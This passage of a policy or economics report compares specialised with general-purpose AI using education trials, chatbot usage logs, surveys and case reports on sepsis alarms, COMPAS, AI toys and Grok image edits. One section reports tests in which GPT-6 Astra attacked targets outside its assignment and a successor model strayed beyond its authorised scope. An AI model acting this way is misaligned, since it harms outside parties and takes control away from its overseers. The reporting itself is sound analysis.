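| Heinz and colleagues | 210 adults | Therapy chatbot, waiting list | Larger fall in symptoms with the chatbot |

The Turkish trial supports only part of the case for narrow AI. It is strong evidence for purpose-first development, but it gives no reason to train a separate model for mathematics. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4, so the difference in exam scores came from what the researchers and teachers had written for it. They decided that the tool was for learning, ruled out giving students the answer, and tested students in a way that could have revealed a failure. A separate mathematics model might have done better still, but no class used one.

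Those who prefer general models can add that the fix cost very little compared with training a model, since the teachers' main extra work was to write solutions and likely mistakes for 57 practice problems. But someone had to notice the harm first. A company that tracked only the practice scores would have seen a 48% improvement and sold the open chatbot to more schools.

Perczel, Chow and Demszky (2025) think that instructions written in ordinary language are only a stopgap, because they cannot capture everything a good teacher does. They developed TeachLM by fine-tuning general models on data from 100,000 hours of one-to-one teaching. Two of them work for Polygence, the company that supplied the data. Their argument is plausible for skills that teachers find hard to describe, such as noticing that a pupil is about to give up.

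Comparing existing studies cannot settle whether specialised AI tools teach better than general-purpose ones. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no reliable difference between platforms or between versions of ChatGPT, which suggests that a better model does not automatically teach better. However, it compared results from different courses and tests, and companies have since replaced the versions it covered. Results also vary widely between studies. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a regularly updated review of AI in mathematics teaching, lists an effect of +1.62 in a study of 60 students using an unmodified AI system and an effect of −0.40 in a study of 86 students using a modified one. Differences that large between small studies could easily hide the effect of specialised training.

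### A trial that could separate design from training

Researchers could fine-tune a copy of a general model on recordings of good tutoring, then run both the original and the copy in two ways, with ordinary instructions and with a design by teachers like the one in Turkey. They would randomly assign students to one of these four otherwise identical chatbots or to a group with no AI. Students would take one test immediately afterward and another several months later, both without AI, and people with no stake in either version would mark the tests.

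If the teachers' design helped both versions equally and fine-tuning made no difference, schools could save the cost of fine-tuning. If the fine-tuned copy did better even with the teachers' design, Perczel and colleagues would have good evidence that fine-tuning adds something instructions cannot. If fine-tuning helped only when the instructions were ordinary, a school could choose whichever was cheaper, fine-tuning or the teachers' design.

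The trial would have to be large. Contractor and Reyes cite a review of 747 randomised trials in education in which the median effect was 0.10 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 1,570 students on each side of a comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size. The four chatbot groups would need about 3,140 students in total, because each student would count towards both the comparison of design and the comparison of training. Classmates tend to get similar results, so randomising whole classes of 25 could raise the total above 10,000 if a tenth of the variation in scores lay between classes.

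A therapy trial could use the same four groups, with clinicians supervising all of them equally and a waiting list only where it was safe to delay treatment. In either field, companies might replace the model before the trial finished. Researchers could reduce that problem by using a model that anyone can download and keep. Other teams could then repeat the trial and check whether the best version still performed best on a newer model.

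## Usage records and surveys

Researchers who run a trial decide which use of AI to test, while chatbot records show which uses people choose for themselves. The records are therefore better evidence than trials on whether anyone could have listed the useful tasks in advance. But they usually end with the conversation, which makes them worse evidence on whether people benefited.

### A few kinds of request

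In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to sort messages from about 1.1 million consumer conversations into 24 categories. Most of them worked for OpenAI. Three groups of categories covered about 77% of use: practical guidance, looking for information, and writing. Tutoring made up 10.2% of messages, general how-to advice 8.5%, and computer programming only 4.2%.

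A planner could have written most of this list before ChatGPT existed, since people already wanted help with homework, letters and recipes. That favours purpose-first development. But the categories are too broad to serve as specifications. "Edit or critique provided text" covers both a love letter and a hospital's discharge summary, and no single test would suit both.

The mix also changed quickly. Between July 2024 and July 2025, writing fell from 36% of use to 24%, and looking for information rose from 14% to 24%. Requests involving images and other media grew from 2% to just over 7%, with a jump in April 2025 after OpenAI added new ways to generate images. A developer who had divided a budget according to the July 2024 shares would have had the wrong proportions a year later. However, the total number of messages grew more than fivefold that year, so requests for writing more than tripled,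 and a good writing tool would still have been worth building.

Small differences between categories deserve little weight because the classifiers sort conversations imperfectly. A later study with the same title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), covers users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and compares its classifiers with human labels. Agreement on whether a conversation was for work, coursework or personal reasons was 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on whether the user wanted information, wanted a task done or was just expressing a feeling was only 0.55.

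### Thousands of rare tasks

The list gets much longer when researchers use finer categories. Anthropic matches conversations with its Claude models to O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) found more than 3,000 work tasks in conversations from November 2025. The most common, correcting errors in software, accounted for 6%. The ten most common together accounted for 24%, and Anthropic (2026) reports that their share had fallen to 19% by February 2026.

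Other records give very different impressions of how concentrated use is, mainly because their categories differ in size.

| Records | What the researchers counted | Share of use |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, consumer accounts, 2024–25 | Top three of seven topic groups | 77% |
| Claude's website and app, February 2026 | Top ten work tasks | 19% |
| Claude inside other companies' software, February 2026 | Top ten work tasks | 33% |
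| Prompts that programmers wrote into software | Top four tasks | Over 48% |

The last row comes from *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), which analyses instructions to AI models found in program code. Question answering appears 14,176 times in that collection, game strategy ten times and policy generation three times.

In an earlier report, based on data from August 2025, Anthropic calculated that the least common 80% of tasks made up 12.7% of use on its website. If the same proportion held for 3,000 tasks, a developer would need tools for the top 600 to cover 87% of requests. At the invented prices in the earlier training-cost example, 600 specialised tools would cost $1.2 billion, while a general model with 600 adaptations would cost about $142 million.

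Each of the other 2,400 tasks would account for about one conversation in 19,000. ChatGPT received 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so if its use were spread in the same way, an average rare task would come up about 140,000 times a day. That might be enough to support a specialised product. A company with ChatGPT's records could identify a rare task and build a product for it, but a small developer cannot see those requests or reach the people who make them. The economic argument about unforeseen uses is therefore strongest for small developers.

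The Department of Labor compiled O\*NET, a list of tasks, to describe paid work. Almost all the tasks in Anthropic's February sample had also appeared in its earlier samples, but a classifier that has to choose from a list cannot discover a use that is missing from it. Many uses also fall outside paid work, and 73% of consumer ChatGPT messages in June 2025 were unrelated to work. When Anthropic (2026) grouped similar conversations without using O\*NET, it found people asking for recipes at about six in the evening and for advice on sleep at about five in the morning.

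A task may also be rare because general models do it badly. Anthropic suggests that a single obstacle, such as data the firm can't access or a regulatory approval that doesn't exist, can prevent a use. Negotiating a circus contract is rare because there are few circuses, but hospitals might rarely use a chatbot to check prescriptions because it can't read their records. In that case, a purpose-built tool could meet a need that barely appears in the logs.

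### More code than software

Records of work done with AI show more than chatbot logs when researchers can follow the work to a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) does this for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compares developers who adopted an AI tool with similar developers, before and after adoption. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40%. The cumulative increase reached 140% with agents that work alongside the programmer and 180% with agents that work alone.

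Much less of this coding activity reached users. MIT Sloan summarises the gains as 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Quartz (2026) reports that lines of code rose by 741% and releases by 20%. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in new apps but no rise in total app use.

They attribute the gap to work that people still have to do, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. If AI became 10% cheaper relative to human work, developers would raise the ratio of AI to human effort by only about 2.5%. For illustration, suppose both kinds of effort carry equal weight in economists' standard formula for combining two inputs, and human effort stays the same. Multiplying the AI's contribution by 2.8 would then raise output by 24%, and no amount of AI could raise it by more than 26%.

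Purpose-first advocates can point out that deciding what to build is part of the human work that AI did not speed up. But app store data is an incomplete measure of what the extra code achieved. People have limited time for apps, so a better app may replace a worse one without raising total use. Software that a company writes for its own staff never reaches an app store.

Some of that internal software is very narrow. HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており* (2026), a Japanese account of Anthropic's interviews with 58 business customers, reports on 100 internal programs that staff had built with AI. Eighty automated manual work, and 20 replaced existing software. Employees outside technical jobs tended to build tools for internal work. They used a general model to make purpose-specific tools that might never have been worth paying a programmer to build. The companies described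 their own successes to the firm that sells the model, so the interviews are better evidence that such tools exist than that they are worth having.

### What companies report

Companies are adopting AI faster than they are reporting profits from it. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) describes organisations using AI in more parts of their business. ICTbusiness' *AI Adoption Outruns Financial Returns* reports that 44% of organisations using AI were scaling it across the whole enterprise, up from 38% a year earlier, but that the effect on company-wide finances still lags. In the previous year's survey, Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025) found that only 39% of respondents reported any effect on their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes.

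The 2026 survey ran online from 4 May to 8 June and drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. The six-point rise in scaling is larger than chance alone would usually produce between two random samples of that size, but different kinds of people may have answered each year. AI agents remained uncommon in any one part of a business, with 12% of all respondents saying their organisations were scaling them in IT and 3% in manufacturing.

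The share of respondents who report an effect on profit does not measure the size of that effect, because a firm whose gain doubles still counts once. The answers are also estimates by people who may have chosen the AI themselves. Eight in ten respondents told McKinsey that AI had improved their own productivity, but a company could still see no profit from this if employees spent the time saved on work that brought in no money. The result also does not favour specialised models, because the survey's profit question covers all kinds of AI.

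Survey estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on the question asked. The US Census Bureau asks whether a business has used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". In early August 2025, 9.7% said yes, up from 3.7% in autumn 2023, according to Anthropic. Almost nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents in 2026 said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function, according to ICTbusiness. The year between the surveys explains only part of the gap. A bakery that used ChatGPT only to write a job advertisement could truthfully say no to the Census Bureau and yes to McKinsey. The Census Bureau also surveys businesses in general, most of which are small, while 36% of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue.

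Company surveys miss most of what people do with consumer chatbots, because it happens outside work. Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson that generative AI was worth at least $97 billion more to Americans in 2024 than they paid for it, a difference known as consumer surplus. Collis and Brynjolfsson inferred its worth from people's choices in experiments.

This is the best reason to think that capability-first deployment has benefited users, but it assumes people know what the product does for them. The Turkish students who copied answers from a chatbot did not realise they had learned less, and they might have paid to keep using it.

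AI can also benefit the user while making someone else worse off. Anthropic reports that automated sales outreach, including drafting cold emails, at least doubled its share of requests from business software in the three months to February 2026. Each request counts as use whether or not the recipient wants the email.

### Learning by trying

Usage records also give some support to capability-first developers' claim that people discover uses only after they have the tool. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to organisations. The amount of text ChatGPT Enterprise produced grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and nearly fourfold among firms that had already adopted it by June 2025.

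Six months after adoption, employees at 973 organisations were using general-purpose AI for writing, research, planning, legal work, finance and much else. The researchers were all OpenAI staff or paid contractors, and they measured the volume of text, which also grows when a new model gives longer answers. The adopting firms tended to be larger and to spend more on research than other firms, so smaller businesses might find fewer uses for the AI.

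Conversations succeed about four percentage points more often for people who have used Claude for at least six months than for other users, after Anthropic adjusts for task, country, model and other factors. Practice may explain this, but people who gave up on Claude are missing from the records, and those who stayed may have been better at using it from the start. The measure of success is also Claude's own judgment of each conversation.

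If practice does matter, a team that chooses a task for AI before anyone has tried the technology may choose the wrong one. To avoid this, it could give a few employees a general model for a month, study how they use it, and then specify and test the most promising use. This would cost little, and the team would still choose a purpose before deploying anything widely.

### AI that arrives with other software

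ChatGPT and Claude users have mostly chosen to open a chatbot. The number of users is weaker evidence of demand when a vendor adds an assistant to software that people already use.

Suppose a vendor adds an assistant to a million office subscriptions and raises the monthly price by $3, and 200,000 people try it in the first month. The vendor can report 200,000 users and $3 million in extra revenue, even if only 50,000 customers would have paid $3 for the assistant by itself. The other 950,000 either pay $3 more for something they value at less than that or cancel. A low opt-out rate would be weak evidence that customers wanted the assistant if the setting were hard to find or they did not know a cheaper plan existed.

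A vendor could measure demand by leaving the assistant switched off for a random group of customers and counting how many turn it on. It could also offer the assistant to another random group as a paid extra, which would give better evidence because those customers would have to spend money to get it. Companies that connect their software to Claude pay for every token. Anthropic found that these companies tended to use it more for expensive tasks than for cheap ones, so they evidently expected the results to be worth the money.

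Records from Bing Copilot, an assistant that Microsoft added to its search engine, suggest that people can find uses for a feature they did not seek out. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports that simple lookups fell from 62.4% of tasks in the first ten days of the study to 49.2% in the last ten, while text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. These are averages for all users, so newcomers with different habits could have caused some of the change. The figures also exclude people who never used the assistant, and their number would matter most in judging whether Microsoft should have added it.

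Employers can also require employees to use AI. Five of the 58 companies that Anthropic interviewed said they had dismissed employees who refused to adopt it, according to HeadTopics. The remaining employees would have had a reason to open the software whether or not it helped them.

### What people say they want

Surveys can ask people what uses they would like, including ones no product offers yet. In April 2026, Anthropic began surveying Claude users about AI and their work, and it linked about 9,700 responses to records of how those people used Claude. Respondents' hopes for the next decade centred on working with AI, keeping meaningful work and automating drudgery. These hopes fit Acemoglu's case for tools that help workers do more, but they don't show whether respondents would want separate tools for that.

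Anthropic also excluded from the sample people who used Claude only occasionally, and people who had tried AI and disliked it had little chance of being counted. About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American employees. The respondents who delegated most to Claude were also the most optimistic about their careers, so a survey of heavy users will tend to make the public look more enthusiastic about AI than it is.

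People may not use AI most often for the work they consider most important. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis made up 33.7% of researchers' Claude sessions, yet the scientists surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. A developer who relied on the usage logs would build another data analysis tool, while one who relied on the survey might build a tool to help run experiments. The scientists could be wrong about what would help them most, but the logs can't show whether they are, because people rarely ask a chatbot to do things they know it can't do.

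Public discussion is also a poor guide to how people use AI. One study that Chatterji and colleagues cite collected examples from Reddit, Quora and online articles, and concluded that therapy and companionship were the most common uses of generative AI. In OpenAI's records, relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games and role play for 0.4%. People are more likely to post about confiding in a chatbot than about asking it to shorten an email. But OpenAI's sample excluded deleted conversations, which may have been more personal than the rest.

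Wording matters even more when people are asked about something unfamiliar. A pollster might ask whether companies should build AI to cure diseases instead of trying to replace human workers, and most people would probably say yes. The same people might also agree that their country should not fall behind its rivals in developing the most capable AI. The first question mentions only a benefit of specialisation, and the second mentions only a drawback. An advocacy group could commission either question and report the percentage accurately. Readers need to know the full wording, the questions that came before it, how the pollster found respondents, and who paid for the poll to interpret the result.

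Polls of AI researchers are also hard to interpret because "artificial general intelligence" has no agreed meaning. A researcher might reject it as a goal, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do, and still prefer a general model for summarising hospital records. Another might hope for it eventually but choose a specialised system like AlphaFold for work on proteins. A clearer survey would have respondents choose between two products that do the same job in a relative's care, given the price and error rate of each.

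## Case reports of tools that helped and products that did harm

Surveys and usage logs rarely show what happened to people after they used a product, but reporters and researchers who investigate a single product can sometimes find out. Their reports describe benefits and harms from both specialised and general systems, and often explain how these came about.

### How AlphaFold was possible

AlphaFold predicts the shape a protein folds into, which largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can measure these shapes, but slowly. A computer cannot try every possible shape either. The biologist Cyrus Levinthal, cited by Google DeepMind (2020), estimated that a typical protein could take about 10³⁰⁰ of them.

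The company already had a definition of success in CASP, a contest that John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded in 1994 and that takes place every two years. The organisers give each team the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose measured shapes are not yet public. The teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the measurements. The main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100 and roughly reflects how much of the chain a prediction puts in the right place. On the hardest proteins, the best score was around 40 in 2016 and under 60 in 2018, when the first AlphaFold took part. The second AlphaFold reached 87 in 2020, according to *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (Smith, 2020).

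DeepMind trained the 2020 version of AlphaFold on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that laboratories had been filling since 1971. STFC, a British public research funder, points out that its instruments and software helped to produce this kind of data. A government that wants another AlphaFold would therefore have to fund decades of measurement as well as a model.

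General research deserves some of the credit too. AlphaFold's network relies on attention, a technique that computer scientists had developed for translating languages.

Few social problems come with the same advantages:

| What the tool predicts | Is there an agreed right answer? | Is there a large public record? | Does the prediction leave the outcome alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shape of a protein | Yes | Yes | Yes |
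| Tomorrow's rainfall | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which patients will develop sepsis | Mostly, though definitions vary | Little, because hospitals keep records private | No, since doctors may treat the patient |
| Who will commit another crime | Only in part, since records show arrests | Some | No, since a judge may detain the person |
| What would make someone less lonely | No | No | No |

The last column matters because acting on a prediction can hide whether it was right. A protein folds in the same way whatever anyone predicts. But if a judge jails a man because a tool rated him dangerous, nobody learns what he would have done if released. If a doctor acts on a warning and the patient stays well, the warning may be recorded as a false alarm even if it was correct.

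Governments can supply some of the missing conditions. They could pay hospitals to pool anonymised records and hold some back to test models in a blind contest. But funding can't create agreement on what a good childhood is, so a team working on that sort of problem shouldn't expect a specialised model to make progress the way AlphaFold did.

### A sepsis alarm at hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company that sells patient-record software, released a specialised model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model had a beneficial purpose and a defined task, and Epic had tested it at three sites.

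Researchers measure a sepsis prediction tool by the chance that it gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. Epic reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model. Tests by outside researchers on 922,754 cases gave a combined result of only 0.65, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results at different hospitals ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

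Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several reasons for the gap. One is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the doctor learns little from an alarm that follows the order. Another is that developers had compared the predictions with labels that did not come from clinical criteria, which means the model's target, though precise, was partly wrong.

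Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can fine-tune on its own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, and it beat the old version at all four, scoring between 0.82 and 0.92. But with the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis, so staff would have to check four to eight patients to find one case.

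The 60% figure leaves out some patients. The researchers followed Epic's advice and excluded people who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. That removed 30% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan, so the tool would have given advance warning of about 42% of cases there.

Relins and Birks's argument about testing holds up in one respect. Sepsis has a clinical definition, so outsiders could calculate the model's error rate, identify probable causes of the errors and measure whether the replacement was better. But they did so after hundreds of hospitals had installed the original model. By August 2025, three years after the second version came out, more than 100 organisations were still using the first. A stated purpose makes a local test possible, but a hospital still has to run the test and act on the result.

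### A risk score for defendants

Relins and Birks acknowledge that narrow tools have a poor record in criminal justice. The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. American courts have used it in bail and sentencing decisions.

In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years. Among those not charged with another crime, COMPAS had rated nearly 45% of Black defendants and about 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high rating meant the same for both groups, because similar shares of the Black and white defendants who received one went on to reoffend.

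Both claims can be true. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 people in each of two groups, and the police later rearrest 500 people in group A and 300 in group B. In each group, the tool flags 60% of those who are rearrested, and 60% of the people it flags are rearrested. It therefore flags 500 people in group A, 200 of them wrongly, and 300 in group B, 120 of them wrongly. A person who is never rearrested has a 40% chance of being wrongly flagged in group A (200 out of 500) and a 17% chance in group B (120 out of 700).

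The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that when two groups have different rates of rearrest, no imperfect tool can give both groups equally reliable warnings and also equal rates of both kinds of error. Whoever specifies the tool has to choose between these two goals, and a court that buys a finished score accepts the vendor's choice.

COMPAS may also have been unnecessary. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, found that it was right about 65% of the time, and that a formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions was about as accurate. Courts had named a purpose before they bought COMPAS, but that had not led them to look for a simpler tool. Wisconsin's supreme court let judges continue to use COMPAS, provided they received written warnings about its limits.

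### Chatbots inside toys

In 2015, the talking doll Hello Barbie could say only lines that writers had prepared. Many newer toys send a child's words over the internet to a general language model, which composes a reply. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), an annual report from the American consumer group PIRG, describes tests of such toys. PIRG bought four but could fully test only three, because the fourth could not stay connected to the internet.

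Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. It told testers where to find knives, pills and matches. In conversations longer than ten minutes, it discussed sex explicitly and raised sexual topics the testers hadn't mentioned. The other two toys tested usually changed the subject or told the user to ask an adult. One of them, Miko 3, retained little of what a tester had just said, which made it duller but also made its conversations less likely to drift.

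OpenAI barred children under 13 from using ChatGPT but let toy companies build products for them on its models. Its policies required those companies to keep minors safe, and it offered them tools to detect harmful content. Murray and colleagues could not establish whether the toy makers had to use these tools or did use them. OpenAI and FoloToy could each assume that the other's work would make the bear suitable for children.

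After PIRG published its findings, OpenAI suspended FoloToy, which took the bear off its website. *AI-powered children's toys are here, but are they safe?* (Bacon, 2025) reports that the company had put the bear back on sale by 28 November, 15 days after PIRG's report came out, saying it had reviewed and strengthened its safety software. Combs (2025) also reports that FoloToy changed the toy after an internal audit.

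A year later, PIRG tested seven toys, and two of them drifted into sexually explicit talk. KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* reports that the safeguards of the Alilo Smart AI Bunny began to weaken after about 20 minutes, and those of the GoLabs AI Panda after 30 to 40. Both toys would probably have passed a ten-minute test. The panda also kept past conversations in memory, so switching it off and on did not restore its safeguards. A small child might continue a conversation from where an older brother had stopped.

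Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed their listings of the toys that PIRG had flagged, KERO reports. California has banned toys with built-in chatbots, according to National Law Review's *AI Toys Face Growing Scrutiny Over Child Safety*. Miko now lets parents switch off its robot's chatbot and keep the robot's original games and stories, which makes the product more like Hello Barbie.

Nobody knows how often children hear anything of this kind. Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit, found that 27% of the responses it got from AI toys were unsuitable for children. The testers were adults who deliberately raised sensitive subjects, so the figure does not measure what children hear in ordinary play. A University of Cambridge study of children using Gabbo, another chatbot toy, found different problems, according to an Ars Technica article on SoylentNews. Gabbo did not talk about drugs,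 but it interrupted the children's games because it was bad at taking turns in conversation, and one girl told it that she loved it.

A specialised model could have the same effects. If a company sets out to make a toy a child's best friend and succeeds, the child may become attached to it even if the toy can say little about matches. The model's breadth explains the explicit conversations much better than it explains the attachment.

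The toys are also poor evidence for comparing the two kinds of model, because outsiders often can't tell which kind a toy contains. Engineers at Miko's parent company told WSB-TV that they had designed the Miko Mini's model from scratch (*‘Would you like to learn how matches work?’*). Murray and colleagues had earlier found a page on the company's website that listed the toy as running on "GPT".

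### Image editing on X

In late 2025, many users of the social network X posted requests for its chatbot, Grok, to undress real people in photographs, including children. AI Forensics, a European research group, studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok over eight days from 25 December. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire" and 2% showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. The researchers used Google's Gemini to estimate people's ages, so the 2% is approximate.

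Vergnolle writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated this number from a sample of images. The true total could be lower or higher, but even a tenth of the estimate would be a serious failure.

Software for faking nude pictures had existed for years. Through Grok, X offered a similar ability on a site that already held a vast number of other people's photographs and gave users an audience for the results. The people in the pictures bore most of the harm, though they had not asked Grok for anything and might not have used X. This is close to the case economists describe, in which something is easy for the user but harms outsiders.

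A reviewer who asked why a stranger should be able to edit someone else's photograph would probably have foreseen this use within minutes. Vergnolle reports that X's three annual risk reports to the European Union never assessed Grok. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January 2026. It is examining, among other things, whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service, according to Mann (2026), in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*.

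Later that month, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into bikinis and other revealing clothing. It also promised to block users from generating such images in countries where they were illegal (Storey, *Ofcom welcomes Grok changes but confirms investigation into Musk's AI will continue*). But in June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit images that were still on Grok's platform. In October, Reuters found that Grok was still producing sexualised images, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

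This is strong evidence against adding a capability to a product without deciding who needs it, but much weaker evidence for narrow AI. "Nudification" apps, for example, do one defined job, which is itself harmful. Such an app would be a bad thing to build even if it had an exact specification and was thoroughly tested.

### A diagnosis from an ordinary chatbot

An American boy called Alex saw 17 doctors over three years, and none could explain his pain. In 2023, his mother typed the notes from his MRI scan into ChatGPT line by line and added her own observations, including that he would not sit cross-legged. ChatGPT suggested tethered cord syndrome, in which tissue holds the spinal cord in place and stretches it as a child grows. A neurosurgeon looked at the scan, confirmed the diagnosis and operated. Holohan (2023) reported the case for the American programme TODAY in *A boy saw 17 doctors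 over 3 years for chronic pain. ChatGPT found the diagnosis*.

A developer of purpose-specific tools would have had little reason to build one for this family, because the condition is rare and the useful clues were split between a radiologist's report and the mother's memory. Each doctor had seen part of the problem. The mother could give a general-purpose model all the information at once, in whatever form she had it, and could try it at almost no cost.

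The suggestion was safe to follow because a specialist could check it against the scan before anyone operated. Using ChatGPT this way is considerably safer than asking a chatbot which drug to take tonight. But ChatGPT only contributed an idea that others had missed, and the process was reliable because of the specialist.

A test published a few months later suggests this may have been unusual. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Large Language Model in Pediatric Case Studies*, Barile and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT 100 children's cases from medical journals. It got 83 wrong, including 11 where its answer was related to the right one but too broad. Journals tend to print difficult cases, and newer models are much better, so the 83% does not apply to an ordinary patient now. But many other parents must have typed in symptoms that year and received a wrong answer, and television programmes had no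 reason to interview them.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

The toys and Grok did harm by answering requests, but in 2026 testers also reported agents that did things nobody had requested. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran it in simulated computer networks with its safeguards against hacking switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment by tampering with software those targets relied on, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, September 2026).

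OpenAI then shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

These agents were general models with assigned tasks, and the tasks alone did not confine them. Epic's alarm could give a wrong result for a patient, but it could not attack another hospital, because it only produced a number. Bengio and colleagues' proposal to limit both what an agent knows and what it may do would address this kind of failure directly. Better-written instructions might reduce it, but the earlier experiments with system prompts give little reason to rely on them.

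The shelved release is also a small counterexample to the claim that competition makes restraint impossible. OpenAI held back even though its rivals might have taken advantage. But it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and a company with no other product might have decided differently.

### Why counting cases gives the wrong answer

One case is enough to disprove a sweeping claim. Epic's model shows that a narrow tool with a good purpose can fail, and Alex's diagnosis shows that a tool can be useful without anyone choosing its task in advance. A well-investigated case can also reveal how a failure happens, such as a safeguard weakening as a conversation gets longer. Engineers can then look for the same fault elsewhere.

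Case reports can't show which kind of AI fails more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies sell 2,000 specialised tools, of which 10% do serious harm, and 50,000 products based on general models, of which 2% do. That makes 200 harmful specialised tools and 1,000 harmful general products. If journalists reported one in twenty of each, readers would see ten stories about specialised tools and 50 about general products. They might conclude that the general products were five times as dangerous, even though those products did serious harm at a fifth of the rate.

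Journalists are also more likely to report on a teddy bear that talks about sex than on a hospital alarm that goes off too often, which adds to the number of stories about general models. But a specialised tool's mistakes are easier to prove. Researchers could compare Epic's scores with hospital records, whereas a misleading sentence in a discharge summary may never be noticed. Relins and Birks value narrow tools most for letting outsiders measure their errors, but this also makes the tools' failures easier to list.

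Successes are also reported selectively. DeepMind had good reason to publicise AlphaFold, but few companies announce that a specialised model failed after years of work.

Even official records can be a poor measure of safety. Murray and colleagues warn that the number of toy recalls does not necessarily reflect how safe toys are, because it also depends on enforcement, how many incidents people report and whether companies cooperate. A count of AI incidents would have the same limitations.

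To estimate the rate of harm, researchers need to know how many products are in use, how much people use them, and how many cause harm that nobody reports. They have only some of this information. Epic says 731 hospitals use the second version of its sepsis model, and Miko claims to have sold more than 700,000 robots. A health service could learn more by requiring its hospitals to register every AI tool they use and then auditing a random sample, including tools no one has complained about.

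## Laws and public policies that start from a system's purpose

A health service that registered its AI tools would have to record what each one is for. European law already makes many companies declare this use, which lawyers call a product's intended purpose. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software counts as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis. General software does not become a medical device just because a hospital uses it.

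Two firms could therefore sell a hospital the same language model under different rules. A firm that advertises it for detecting sepsis in patients' notes must produce clinical evidence that the product works. A firm that advertises it for summarising any document need not, even though a doctor might paste in the same notes and ask about sepsis. The rule makes firms prove what they claim, but it also gives them a reason not to advertise uses that their customers will try anyway.

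The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also starts from purpose. An organisation must collect personal data for specific, stated purposes and may not reuse them in ways incompatible with those purposes. This principle, called purpose limitation, is fairly easy to apply to a specialised model. A hospital can say that it wants to train a sepsis alarm on 10,000 patient records, and a regulator can judge whether that is close enough to the original purpose of treating those patients. The developer of a general model can say only that it is training a general model, so people learn very little about what their data will help to do.

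Wang and colleagues think that developers who trained general models on EU residents' personal data probably broke the GDPR. They ask what regulators should do about someone who fine-tunes such a model for a local purpose. The GDPR allows several legal grounds besides consent for processing personal data, so whether the training was lawful may differ from one developer to another.

### How the AI Act sorts systems

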